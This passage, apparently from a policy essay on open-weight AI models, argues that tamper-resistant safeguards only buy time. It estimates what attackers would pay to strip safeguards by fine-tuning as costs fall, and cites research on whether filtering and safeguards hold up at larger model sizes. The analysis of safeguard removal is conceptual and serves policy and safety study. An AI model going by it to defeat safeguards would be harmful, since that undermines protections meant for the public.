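today. If the attacker has $10,000 and costs halve every year, three years of protection require an attack that costs $80,000 now. If costs fall to a quarter each year, the figure is $640,000. There is also an upper limit, because no attacker would pay more to undo a safeguard than to train an equivalent model from scratch, and that price is falling too. Tamper resistance therefore buys time at best. A closed model's safeguards face a similar deadline, since they lose much of their value once an open model can do the same things. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the leading closed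 ones by six to twelve months, and *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers, puts the gap at about three.

There is some evidence that safeguards become stronger as models grow, which would weaken the argument. Roland and colleagues trained GRAM and filtered models at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subject, and fine-tuning closed less of that gap. But the larger models were still better at the subject than the smaller ones, and absolute ability is what matters to an attacker. The largest was also less than a twentieth the size of gpt-oss-120b.
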